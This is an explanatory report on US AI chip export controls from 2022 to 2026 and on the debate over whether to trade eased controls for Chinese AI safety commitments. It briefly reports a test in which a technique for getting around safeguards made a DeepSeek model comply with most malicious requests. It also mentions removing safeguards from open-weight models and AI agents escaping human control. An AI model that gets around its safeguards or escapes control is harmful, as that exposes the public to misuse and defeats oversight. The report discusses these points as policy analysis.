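# US chip export controls and the US–China talks on AI risk

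## What the controls cover and how they came to meet the AI risk talks

Export controls bar companies from sending certain goods, software and technology abroad without a licence, which the government can refuse. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, and to the tools used to make those chips, in order to keep the best of both out of China. Since 2024 American and Chinese officials have met to discuss the dangers of AI. At these AI risk talks China has protested against the controls, and American officials have refused to discuss them. Analysts disagree about whether Washington should ever ease the controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, and about whether its refusal to try such a trade made the first talks fail.

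A good deal depends on what exactly the controls cover, because "easing" them could mean several quite different things.

### The chips and the American technology behind them

Developers build an AI model by running vast amounts of data through it on many processors at once, and they need more processors to serve the finished model to users. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology and China policy in Joe Biden's White House, said on a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that officials there expected models to improve as developers put more compute (computing power) into them. Some of his colleagues were certain of this, while McGuire thought it was a strong possibility and believed the controls were worth having either way.

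A leading data centre might hold 100,000 Nvidia processors, each costing tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, which the Washington research institute CSIS published after new rules came out in December 2024. Company leaders were already discussing sites with a million or more processors.

No country makes such chips alone. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that American firms accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 percent, and that China's Huawei had a small but growing share. Five companies dominate chipmaking tools: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands.

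The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Under this rule, the United States can claim authority over a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the US. In the legal study *Out of Control*, Teter (2026) dates the rule to 1959 and finds that it covered military items and satellites for sixty years without much controversy.

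That changed in 2020, when the first Trump administration applied the rule to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and administers the controls, explained the new version with an example in the Federal Register (2020). Suppose Huawei designs a chip and a factory outside the United States makes it. If any machine essential to production, including testing equipment, is the product of specified American technology or software, the factory needs an American licence to ship the chip to Huawei, even if the factory isn't American-owned. In practice, the rule stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

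Biden's officials adapted the device. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the 2020 rule cut one company off from chips in general, while the later rules cut a whole country off from certain kinds of chip. The device works because nobody can currently make advanced chips without using American technology at some stage. Teter argues that the company-based version probably breaches international law, or soon will, because it now covers hundreds of firms and reaches goods with no bearing on security, such as old laptops and games consoles. Her argument is weaker against the later chip rules, which apply only to products that the government has identified as sensitive.

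### From October 2022 to January 2025

The first round of controls took effect on 7 October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT was released. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for high-performance chips bound for China, computers containing them, many goods destined for Chinese supercomputers, and certain chipmaking tools. Two new foreign direct product rules extended the chip and supercomputer controls to some goods made abroad. Americans also needed a licence to help a Chinese plant make advanced chips, even if the goods involved were outside US jurisdiction.

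The Bureau gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and keep its own citizens under surveillance. The Bureau was worried about what the Chinese state would do with AI that worked as intended, whereas people usually use "AI risk" to mean accidents and loss of control.

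Nvidia responded by building chips for China that fell just under the limits. These were the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with the link between processors slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 the Bureau began to judge chips by total processing performance and performance density, which is roughly performance per square millimetre, so a slower link no longer exempted a powerful chip. It also added chipmaking tools to the list and extended the licence requirement for chips to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because US officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, with fewer cores but very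 fast memory, which suits it to running trained models.

The third round of controls, in December 2024, mainly targeted high-bandwidth memory. This is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor quickly, so that the processor spends less time waiting. CSIS cites an estimate that it accounts for about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. Three companies dominate the market, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and until then Chinese firms could buy from them in huge volumes. Under the new limit of 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, China could still buy the generation that dates from 2016, with conditions, but nothing newer.

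The December round also had the widest controls on chipmaking tools. In its summary, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), the law firm Morgan Lewis counts 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and 140 additions to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that need special licences. A new foreign direct product rule could apply to any listed tool containing even one chip made with the help of American equipment. Read literally, this covers a machine that a Chinese firm builds from Chinese chips. CSIS thought that Washington did not expect to enforce the rule there; the pressure fell on companies in allied countries, and Japan and the Netherlands could exempt exports from their own territory by running equivalent controls.

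When the Bureau of Industry and Security explained the memory controls in its December rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), it wrote that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. These are standard AI safety concerns, so by the end of 2024 the official case for the controls had begun to overlap with the subject of the talks, though military modernisation was still the main reason given.

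In the last week of Biden's presidency, his administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could trade advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Every other country had a quota equivalent to up to 50,000 H100 chips from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model, and was meant to stop Chinese firms from renting chips in third countries.

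Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce it. The Congressional Research Service lists the rule as rescinded, while McGuire said in 2026 that it was technically still on the books.

### Four things Washington could ease

Finished chips are the most obvious item the controls cover. They add compute as soon as a data centre installs them, and the seller cannot take them back, though it can stop later shipments. They also vary in power, so an offer of chips means little unless it specifies which ones. The H20 is the weakest of the Nvidia chips now under debate. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are more powerful than either.

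High-bandwidth memory would help China build its own AI chips. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and at the end of 2024 it was buying the memory for them from the same three foreign companies as everyone else, chiefly Samsung.

Chipmaking tools take longer to have an effect, but the effect lasts longer because a factory that has them can keep producing chips after American policy changes. McGuire called equipment the foundation of the whole scheme, but it is also the part that Washington controls least by itself. The American Action Forum puts the American share of value added in the tool industry at 41 percent, with Europe and Japan at 24 percent each, so any deal on tools would also involve the Dutch and Japanese governments.

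Rented access differs because most of it is already legal. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in a data centre abroad without importing anything. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on an American cloud service. He acknowledged the old argument for allowing this, that a cloud company can cut a customer off, but no longer found it convincing. A customer who hides behind a front company is also hard to cut off. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such rentals under export control law. Unless it or something like it takes effect, there isn't much for Washington to ease, but it could offer a standstill, a promise not to add new controls.

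### How the Bureau decides on a licence

The exporter, which may be a foreign company, first works out whether American rules apply. They do if the goods come from the United States, if controlled American parts exceed a set share of the goods' value (usually 25 percent), or if a foreign direct product rule covers them. The exporter then checks what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used. Any one of these can mean that the exporter needs a licence.

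If a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau. Executive Order 12981, which Bill Clinton signed in 1995, also gives the departments of State, Defense and Energy the right to review applications. But the outcome usually follows from the Bureau's announced review policy for that class of goods. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from the position that they should refuse. A chip that people say Washington has "banned" is formally subject only to a licence requirement and a declared intention to turn applications down. Under "case-by-case review", the outcome is open. The 2022 rule kept case-by-case review for chipmaking items going to plants in China whose owners are based in the United States or certain partner countries, and told officials to weigh the level of technology, the plant's customers and its plans for complying with the rules.

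Washington can therefore loosen a control without repealing anything. It did so in January 2026, when the Bureau moved the H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition of the change, according to Tang and Tran, is that total shipments to China stay at or below half of what American customers receive. The Bureau can also tighten controls by sending letters to individual companies, as it did in 2025 when it imposed a licence requirement on makers of chip-design software. Slow processing can stop trade with no change of policy. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports a March 2026 survey of chip and information technology companies in which 56 percent said their reviews had taken more than 180 days on average. The survey covered far more than AI chips and did not measure whether the delays were intentional. Still, a Chinese negotiator who had been promised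 eased controls would want to know how quickly the licences would be issued.

### Linkage and separate tracks

Linkage means making an outcome on one issue depend on an outcome on another. Between chips and AI safety it could take three forms.

The friendliest way to use the controls in the talks is as a concession. Washington eases them, or agrees to a standstill, and Beijing accepts commitments on AI safety in exchange. The version in which Washington eases controls is a chips-for-safety deal. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, leaned in this direction. He suggested that Washington might have recruited China to jointly control the technology's spread if it had not set out to deprive China of chips, and he asked whether incentives could still work where pressure had not.

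Linkage can also take the form of pressure, in which Washington tightens controls until Beijing negotiates and is willing to ease them if it does. Washington used this kind of pressure over trade in 2025, when it restricted chip-design software and then dropped the restriction after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. The ordinary case for the controls is different, though easily confused with pressure. McGuire, for example, wants the controls to keep China behind and would not lift them in return for any Chinese promise about safety, so his position involves no linkage.

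A precondition is blunter: one government refuses to talk about AI safety until the controls change. It favours whichever side wants the talks less.

The alternative to all three is separate tracks, where each issue has its own negotiation and neither side trades a concession on one issue for a concession on another. McGuire's model is the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow opposed each other on nearly everything but quietly cooperated on locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because each preferred that the other's weapons stay secure. Separate tracks can produce only commitments that both sides already want.

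American officials long assumed that export controls should be kept separate from negotiations. The controls "were never treated as bargaining chips", according to CSIS, and governments adjusted them only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. But even before the trades of 2025, the diffusion rule offered countries in the middle tier more chips in return for agreements with Washington, and the Carnegie Endowment counts such leverage among the rule's purposes. So the Biden administration did not object in principle to exchanging chips for promises, only to doing so with China.

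### The meetings

The controls came first, by 19 months, and afterwards the two kept close company. The October 2023 rules appeared in the Federal Register three weeks before Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside; the December 2024 rules took effect 16 days after the two leaders met in Lima. The meetings that matter are these:

- Woodside, California, 15 November 2023: Biden and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI.
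- Geneva, 14 May 2024: officials from the two governments hold the first AI risk talks.
- Lima, 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Beijing, May 2026: Donald Trump and Xi meet, with AI back on the agenda.
- Washington, September 2026: Trump and Xi meet again, and the American side announces what it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue.
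- Shenzhen, November 2026: China is due to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, the next occasion for the two leaders to meet.

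## The case for keeping the controls out of the talks

Several American analysts who favour talking to China about AI want to keep the export controls off the agenda. Some want Washington to tighten the controls in the meantime, because they think Beijing will accept limits on AI only once China has fallen far behind. Others want to handle the controls and the talks separately, with the talks aiming for much less than an agreement.

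### Tighter controls now, an agreement later

Chris McGuire has made the most detailed case for pressure. Before he joined Biden's White House, he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. Shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* for a dialogue limited to safety, together with much tougher controls.

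He thinks the United States and China will eventually have to cooperate on the danger that terrorists could use an AI model to develop a biological weapon, which could be catastrophic for both countries. But he believes Beijing worries far more about falling further behind the United States than about this danger. He estimates that China is eight months behind and says its leaders think they can close the gap. He thinks they want a safety dialogue because they hope to get technology from it. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation complained about the chip controls. He also says that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages.

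McGuire concludes that an effective agreement is out of reach as long as China thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear what the United States would do if it cheated. A serious agreement would probably slow Chinese AI development, and a country that expects to draw level has little reason to accept that. Talks might build useful relationships, but he doesn't expect them to change Beijing's mind. For that, Washington would have to change China's situation, and he sees three ways to do it:

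1. Washington could loosen the controls and let China catch up. It would then have to hope that Beijing kept its side of any agreement and didn't turn its stronger AI against the United States. McGuire rejects this as a gamble on China's goodwill.
2. Washington could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every route through which Chinese companies still get American compute: legal purchases, rented cloud access, smuggling, and chips that Chinese factories make with American tools.
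3. Washington could leave the controls as they are and wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. McGuire rejects this because the disaster would have to be terrible enough to work.

McGuire chooses maximum pressure. He expects that if the American lead in AI were wide and growing, China would see American models as a profound threat to its security and would have reason to negotiate for even modest limits on them. China would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect the United States to use its better AI to catch violations and then retaliate. He has in mind a trade in which each side accepts limits on its AI in exchange for limits on the other's, and chips play no part.

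McGuire thinks tighter controls could stretch the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He doesn't show how he arrived at those figures, but he reasons that Chinese firms depend heavily on American compute and that developers need far more of it with each generation of models. The size of the current lead is uncertain, and Sebastian Mallaby put it at three to six months on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. McGuire himself said there that distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one, works against a wider lead, because Chinese developers can learn more by copying American models as those models improve. His answer was that Washington should tighten everything else as well. That may be right, but it means chip controls alone might not produce a two-year lead.

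The podcast also contains a safety argument for the controls that doesn't depend on China agreeing to anything. McGuire said the best open models now come from China. Anyone can download such a model and strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. If open models are the danger, slowing Chinese developers reduces it directly. The benefit would be temporary, though. McGuire expects that as developers learn to do more with less compute, a small model on an ordinary computer could in theory have the most worrying abilities.

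### Anthropic's memo and Bessent's remark

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the policy memo *2028* on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. The memo describes two futures, one in which the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead of China and one in which the two sides are nearly level. The company argues that a close race is bad for safety in both countries because AI companies would feel pressure to release models faster and skip precautions, and governments would put off regulation for fear of falling behind. In Anthropic's view, a long lead would give democracies time to work out rules and offer the best prospects for productive engagement with China on safety.

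The memo has some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation applied a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These differences are large, but they don't show that the close race caused them. Chinese labs might be just as careless if they were two years behind, or more careless if they were desperate to catch up.

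It's also unclear how much a lead over China would ease the pressure on American companies, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with one another. The argument about governments seems stronger. A politician who opposes AI regulation because China might overtake the United States would find that harder to argue if China were two years behind.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese labs, and its business would benefit if Washington restricted their access to chips and chipmaking tools, punished distillation, and promoted American AI abroad. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made a similar point about a different policy essay, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wrote that the company needs to show investors that it leads on safety and to consolidate its advantages in a crowded market. A Chinese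 university has its own reasons to be critical, and neither side's interests settle whether the argument is correct. But Anthropic's confidence that a long lead would be good for safety shouldn't count for much as evidence.

The pressure argument also depends a good deal on when transformative AI arrives. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding disputes seven of the memo's assumptions, starting with the idea that transformative AI will arrive within two years and that only what happens before then will decide the competition. He points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected such systems in 2026 or 2027, whereas the memo says 2028. A lead of 12 to 24 months is most valuable if something decisive happens while it lasts. If nothing does, Washington has to keep holding China back year after year, and China has all that time to build its own chip industry.

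Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a simpler version of the argument when he announced the new talks. The news site Domino Theory reports that he told CNBC on 14 May that he didn't think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were "this far ahead of us". He also spoke in the interview of putting in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values", according to the reporter David Lawder.

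This sounds like McGuire's position, but Bessent didn't say what part export controls played in keeping the lead, and the administration had relaxed the control on the H200 chip four months earlier. When CNBC asked him about approvals for H200 sales, he said he had no knowledge of them and that the Commerce Department made those decisions. His remark also better explains why the United States would agree to talks than why China would. An administration that feels it is winning may be more relaxed about talking. But McGuire says China had long sought a dialogue on AI safety, which suggests it didn't need to be behind to want talks.

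### Talks with nothing to trade

The day before Trump and Xi met, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued that Washington should reject any chips-for-safety deal, as it did in 2024 (Singer 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He wants the two governments to talk only about how to test models for the most extreme risks.

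Singer compares testing AI to crash-testing cars. Neither country has settled standards for this, and the job is harder than with cars because developers update a model after its release and users discover abilities that nobody knew it had. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problem before release. But Singer thinks they should withhold their methods for making a model disclose sensitive data, and any specialist knowledge, in biology for example, that could increase the danger. He also wants the US government to involve AI companies, partly so that officials don't give away secrets by accident.

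He thinks such a conversation is possible now because China has begun to take these risks more seriously. He cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own evaluations for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. One lab is weak evidence about a whole country, but it suggests the Americans would have someone to talk to.

Singer says little about why a chips-for-safety deal would be a mistake, but his Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2026) gives a reason in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Sheehan argues that making AI safe is a complex and constantly changing problem, so progress takes a sustained desire to solve it. A government that took it on only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. For example, a lab could run every test that a deal required and take no interest in the results. Sheehan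 would walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain for chips.

Sheehan's argument is a good one against trading chips for safety research, but it is weaker against trading them for a specific promise. Suppose China agreed not to release the weights of its most capable models. Even if it agreed reluctantly, the promise would keep the weights off the internet as long as China kept it. The argument therefore rules out only those chips-for-safety deals where the quality of the work depends on whether people care about it.

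Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead of a bargain. Each country would reduce the risks from its own systems because it believes its own security requires this, regardless of what the other does. Talks would help by spreading good methods and showing each side what the other is doing. Sheehan expects that without that information, leaders in both countries will assume the other side has abandoned safety to win. American officials can't simply believe a Chinese counterpart who says he takes a risk "very seriously", but Sheehan thinks they could tell over a series of technical conversations whether he had really thought about it.

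The most modest proposal comes from MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want technical experts from government agencies on both sides to meet regularly and exchange methods for dealing with a short list of problems, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make concessions, and MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject a trade in which Washington allows China more powerful chips and China restrains its open-source models. They think any discussion of the export controls should take place elsewhere.

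They also think McGuire is asking for too much. He hopes talks will eventually lead to limits on both countries' AI, which they think treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. They would postpone red lines and release restrictions until the two sides have built some trust. Their model is the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They say each government already held this position for its own reasons, and the two governments only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

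MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington, for its part, shouldn't use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, which is what the export controls are for. They warn against pressing China to give up open-source models, since Beijing would see this as an attack on its competitiveness and the United States doesn't restrict its own. This would keep the talks and the controls separate, but it would also mean that Washington couldn't ask for restraint on open-source models, one of the biggest safety problems.

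The scope of the talks would depend partly on what China wants to discuss. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, reports that one Chinese scholar hopes for joint work on AI agents that escape human control and on terrorist misuse of AI, both of which are close to what the Americans have in mind. But he also wants agreed red lines on military AI and cooperation on employment, climate change and public health. An American delegation told to discuss only testing might find even this friendly agenda too broad.

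### What the nuclear locks show

On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, McGuire cited Cold War locks on nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, as an example of rivals cooperating on safety. The locks require a code before anyone can arm a weapon, which protects it from thieves and rogue officers.

McGuire favours pressure, but his example better supports separate tracks. Moscow took an interest in locks because it wanted control over its own weapons, and nothing in his account suggests that it first had to be far behind or afraid of reprisal. Washington didn't have to offer anything in return, either. But McGuire told the story in a few sentences, without giving dates or saying what the Americans passed on, so his account doesn't show how much technical detail two rivals can safely share.

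Safety is harder to separate from capability in AI than in nuclear weapons. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but Sheehan warns that there can be a fine line between working out how to test an AI for a dangerous ability and working out how to build that ability. He suggests weighing a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. If it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. This conflicts slightly with McGuire's rule that neither country should help the other develop advanced AI, just as the superpowers never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes. McGuire would have to make an exception for techniques that mostly improve safety, and someone would have to decide which techniques qualify.

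The hotline between Moscow and Washington is another precedent. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites its value in crises and recommends similar channels for AI, with voluntary norms and no binding commitments. Like the locks, a hotline is useful to both sides as soon as it opens, even if they distrust each other.

### Would China negotiate under pressure?

The pressure argument is weakest on China's likely reaction. Governments usually give in to pressure to make it stop, but McGuire would keep the controls in place whatever Beijing promised about safety. He also doesn't say how large an American lead would be enough. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he said that however far ahead the United States is, being that far ahead is better than being closer. A Chinese leader who heard that could reasonably decide to spend everything on domestic chips and treat American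 safety proposals as another way to keep China down. McGuire says Beijing already sees arms control this way, so his policy could reinforce the attitude he is trying to change.

McGuire answers that China would be bargaining for protection from American models, which would make a deal worthwhile even without relief from the controls. A little evidence supports this. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company wouldn't release to the public. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had produced a Gatling gun. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart the talks. So fear of an American model may have helped bring about a dialogue. But agreeing to talk is still far from accepting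 limits, and the Chinese government may simply want a similar model of its own.

McGuire's bargain would also require the United States to accept some limits on its own AI when it is furthest ahead and has the least reason to do so. He calls those limits modest but doesn't say what they would be. He says any agreement made today would be impossible to verify, but he expects superior American AI to make China fear detection later. He doesn't explain how a better model would find, say, a secret training run.

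Nuclear history supports McGuire's argument less than he suggests. He writes that US–Russian nuclear negotiations produced no substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the two countries signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within nine months of it. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of US cooperation with its rivals, partly supports him. Moscow took two weeks to reject Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights. But the study also covers the moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, which began with a Soviet offer to stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The moratorium was a substantive result, even though it didn't last.

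A bigger problem is that McGuire's example supports the option he rejects. In his telling, a shared scare changed minds in Washington and Moscow, and he gives no case where a widening lead did. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, which fits his theory up to a point. But the Soviet Union responded by building more missiles, and the two countries agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Being behind seems to have made Moscow want to build more weapons before it negotiated.

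Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, complained that Anthropic's memo doesn't explain why deeper engagement on safety would survive the diplomatic consequences of "sharper competitive denial", Domino Theory reports. He thinks publicly attributing China's progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will make technical talks harder. The people who know most about how Chinese labs test their models work in those labs. If American officials and companies are calling them thieves, Beijing has little reason to let them attend the talks, and they have little reason to be frank if they do.

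The best reply is that China would be acting in its own interest. McGuire argued on the podcast that no government wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to produce, so the two countries can work on that problem while competing fiercely on everything else. Events in 2026 offer some support. China's foreign ministry confirmed the new dialogue on 19 May, five days after Anthropic published its memo, with most of the controls still in force. But Washington had recently loosened one control with its H200 decision, and Beijing might have reacted very differently if that decision had gone the other way.

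The reply also covers only measures that China already wants for its own benefit, such as better tests and warnings about dangerous incidents. McGuire wants to eventually limit Chinese AI development as well, which he says China doesn't want, so his plan depends on his prediction about fear coming true. MacCarthy and Schonander don't rely on that prediction because they don't ask for limits. They would face difficulty later if the experts agreed that some kind of model was too dangerous to release and neither government would hold back alone. Sheehan concedes that his own approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

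## The case for trading eased controls for safety commitments

MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone limits on releasing AI models until Washington and Beijing trust each other more. Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, doesn't think the two governments can wait. He wants them to agree to ban publishing the most powerful models for anyone to download. He would consider loosening chip controls if China wouldn't sign otherwise.

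Mallaby defended the controls in the *Washington Post* in January 2023 because he expected them to keep China from building the most advanced AI. He changed his mind in 2026, when he spent eight days in China promoting his book about DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. He then argued in the *New York Times* that the controls had failed, and he explained his reasons to *The Wire China* in May, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing.

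### Why Mallaby thinks the controls failed

His simplest point is that Chinese companies have built strong models despite the controls. He told The Wire China that they were six months behind the Americans, and in June he said eight months in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at only two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, even though Washington kept tightening the controls. An article in Lawfare also concludes that three years of restrictions did not create a lasting gap.

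The controls may have had some effect even if the gap between US and Chinese models is small. Chinese models might be better still if developers there had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. Mallaby accepts that the controls slow China a little, but he doesn't think a lead of a few months is worth much. In his view, how quickly a country puts AI to work in its companies and armed forces matters more, and many things besides the quality of the model slow that down. A law firm, for example, needs its clients' consent before it feeds their data to an AI.

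Mallaby thinks many people in Silicon Valley supported the controls because they expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI writes better AI so quickly that nobody can catch up with whoever achieves it first. The head of one major lab told him two or three years ago that it didn't matter if the controls were leaky, because they only had to slow China down for three or four years. When Mallaby raised this in their Council on Foreign Relations debate, McGuire replied that Biden's officials hadn't relied on an intelligence explosion and wanted the largest lead they could get. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a different account, in which the idea that the winner would dominate for good became popular in policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. Both accounts could be true, since the first controls predate ChatGPT.

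Mallaby's main complaint is that the controls deprived Washington of a partner. He thinks American officials faced two threats in 2022: China might use powerful AI against the United States, or the technology might spread to terrorists, criminals and rogue states. He says they had to choose which to prioritise, because China wouldn't help Washington keep AI away from others while Washington was denying it chips. He told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression" and that Americans should try to imagine being on the receiving end.

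Nobody can know whether China would have helped if Washington had made the other choice. Mallaby's evidence is that in the 30 or so conversations he had on his trip, people brought up AI safety before he did. One of them was a university president who belonged to a group of AI experts advising China's annual political meetings. But Mallaby's translator warned him that this was a conversation among an elite, and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except speeding up. Mallaby admits he may have met the more liberal people. His trip is reasonable evidence that some Chinese experts worry about safety, but weak evidence about what the Party would have accepted in 2022.

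### Models without a kill switch

Mallaby worries most about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and Mallaby stresses that nobody can switch them off. He cites a large cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies control access to their models, so they could cut the attackers off when they learned of the attack. They couldn't have done that if the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model and run it themselves.

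Mallaby expects this to become urgent soon. If Chinese labs are eight or even 15 months behind, one of them will soon match Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public. He expects that lab to release its model openly, as Chinese labs usually have. In June 2026 the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026) describes as near-frontier.

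Mallaby told Kurtz-Phelan how this could lead to an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis. In his scenario, DeepSeek builds a model as capable as Mythos, the Chinese government tells it to wait while officials check the model, and Washington finds out. The two governments then have a few days to negotiate a restriction that neither has wanted to discuss. He would rather they started discussing it now. He complained that the Trump officials he had met talked about staying ahead of China but said nothing about the spread of AI to anyone else.

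Mallaby is much less worried about China itself having powerful AI. He argues that the superpowers deterred each other in the Cold War, and that the only country ever to use atomic bombs did so when no one else had them. He suggests that a somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising. This is the weakest part of his case, because a government can usually tell who launched a nuclear missile at it but may struggle to trace a cyberattack, so the threat of retaliation may not deter cyberattacks as well. Mallaby doesn't rely heavily on this argument, though. He says he is happy for the United States to stay more powerful than China, but he cares more about keeping the technology away from criminals.

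### The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Mallaby models his proposed agreement on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear programmes. In return, they could have nuclear technology for peaceful uses such as generating electricity. The countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

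In Mallaby's version, the American and Chinese governments would each review powerful models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow open-weight releases of dangerous ones. Other countries could have AI if they followed the same rules. Mallaby thinks they would have to accept, because no other country can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. He would also let a country with a responsible AI safety institute operate its own kill switch, so that its companies wouldn't have to fear a US president cutting them off arbitrarily.

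Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who has debated this with Mallaby, doesn't think the nuclear comparison is very good. A nuclear weapon looks nothing like a power station, but the same AI model can help one person fix a software flaw and another exploit it. That makes it hard to write a treaty that defines unacceptable uses. Mallaby's proposal avoids some of the difficulty because it restricts how companies release a model, regardless of how people intend to use it. But the two governments would still have to agree on which models are too dangerous to publish.

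The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits other countries better than it fits China. The United States and the Soviet Union were on the same side of the treaty's bargain, since both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Washington didn't trade advanced technology for Soviet support, and it kept its Cold War restrictions on technology exports. If Washington and Beijing have a similar shared interest in AI, the treaty is a precedent for cooperating without easing the controls. McGuire made much the same point in the Council on Foreign Relations debate, saying that the two countries could borrow ideas from the treaty while competing fiercely. He also noted that China didn't join it until 1992. A similar 24-year delay would make an AI treaty useless against a model that a Chinese lab might publish next year.

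### How much Mallaby would give

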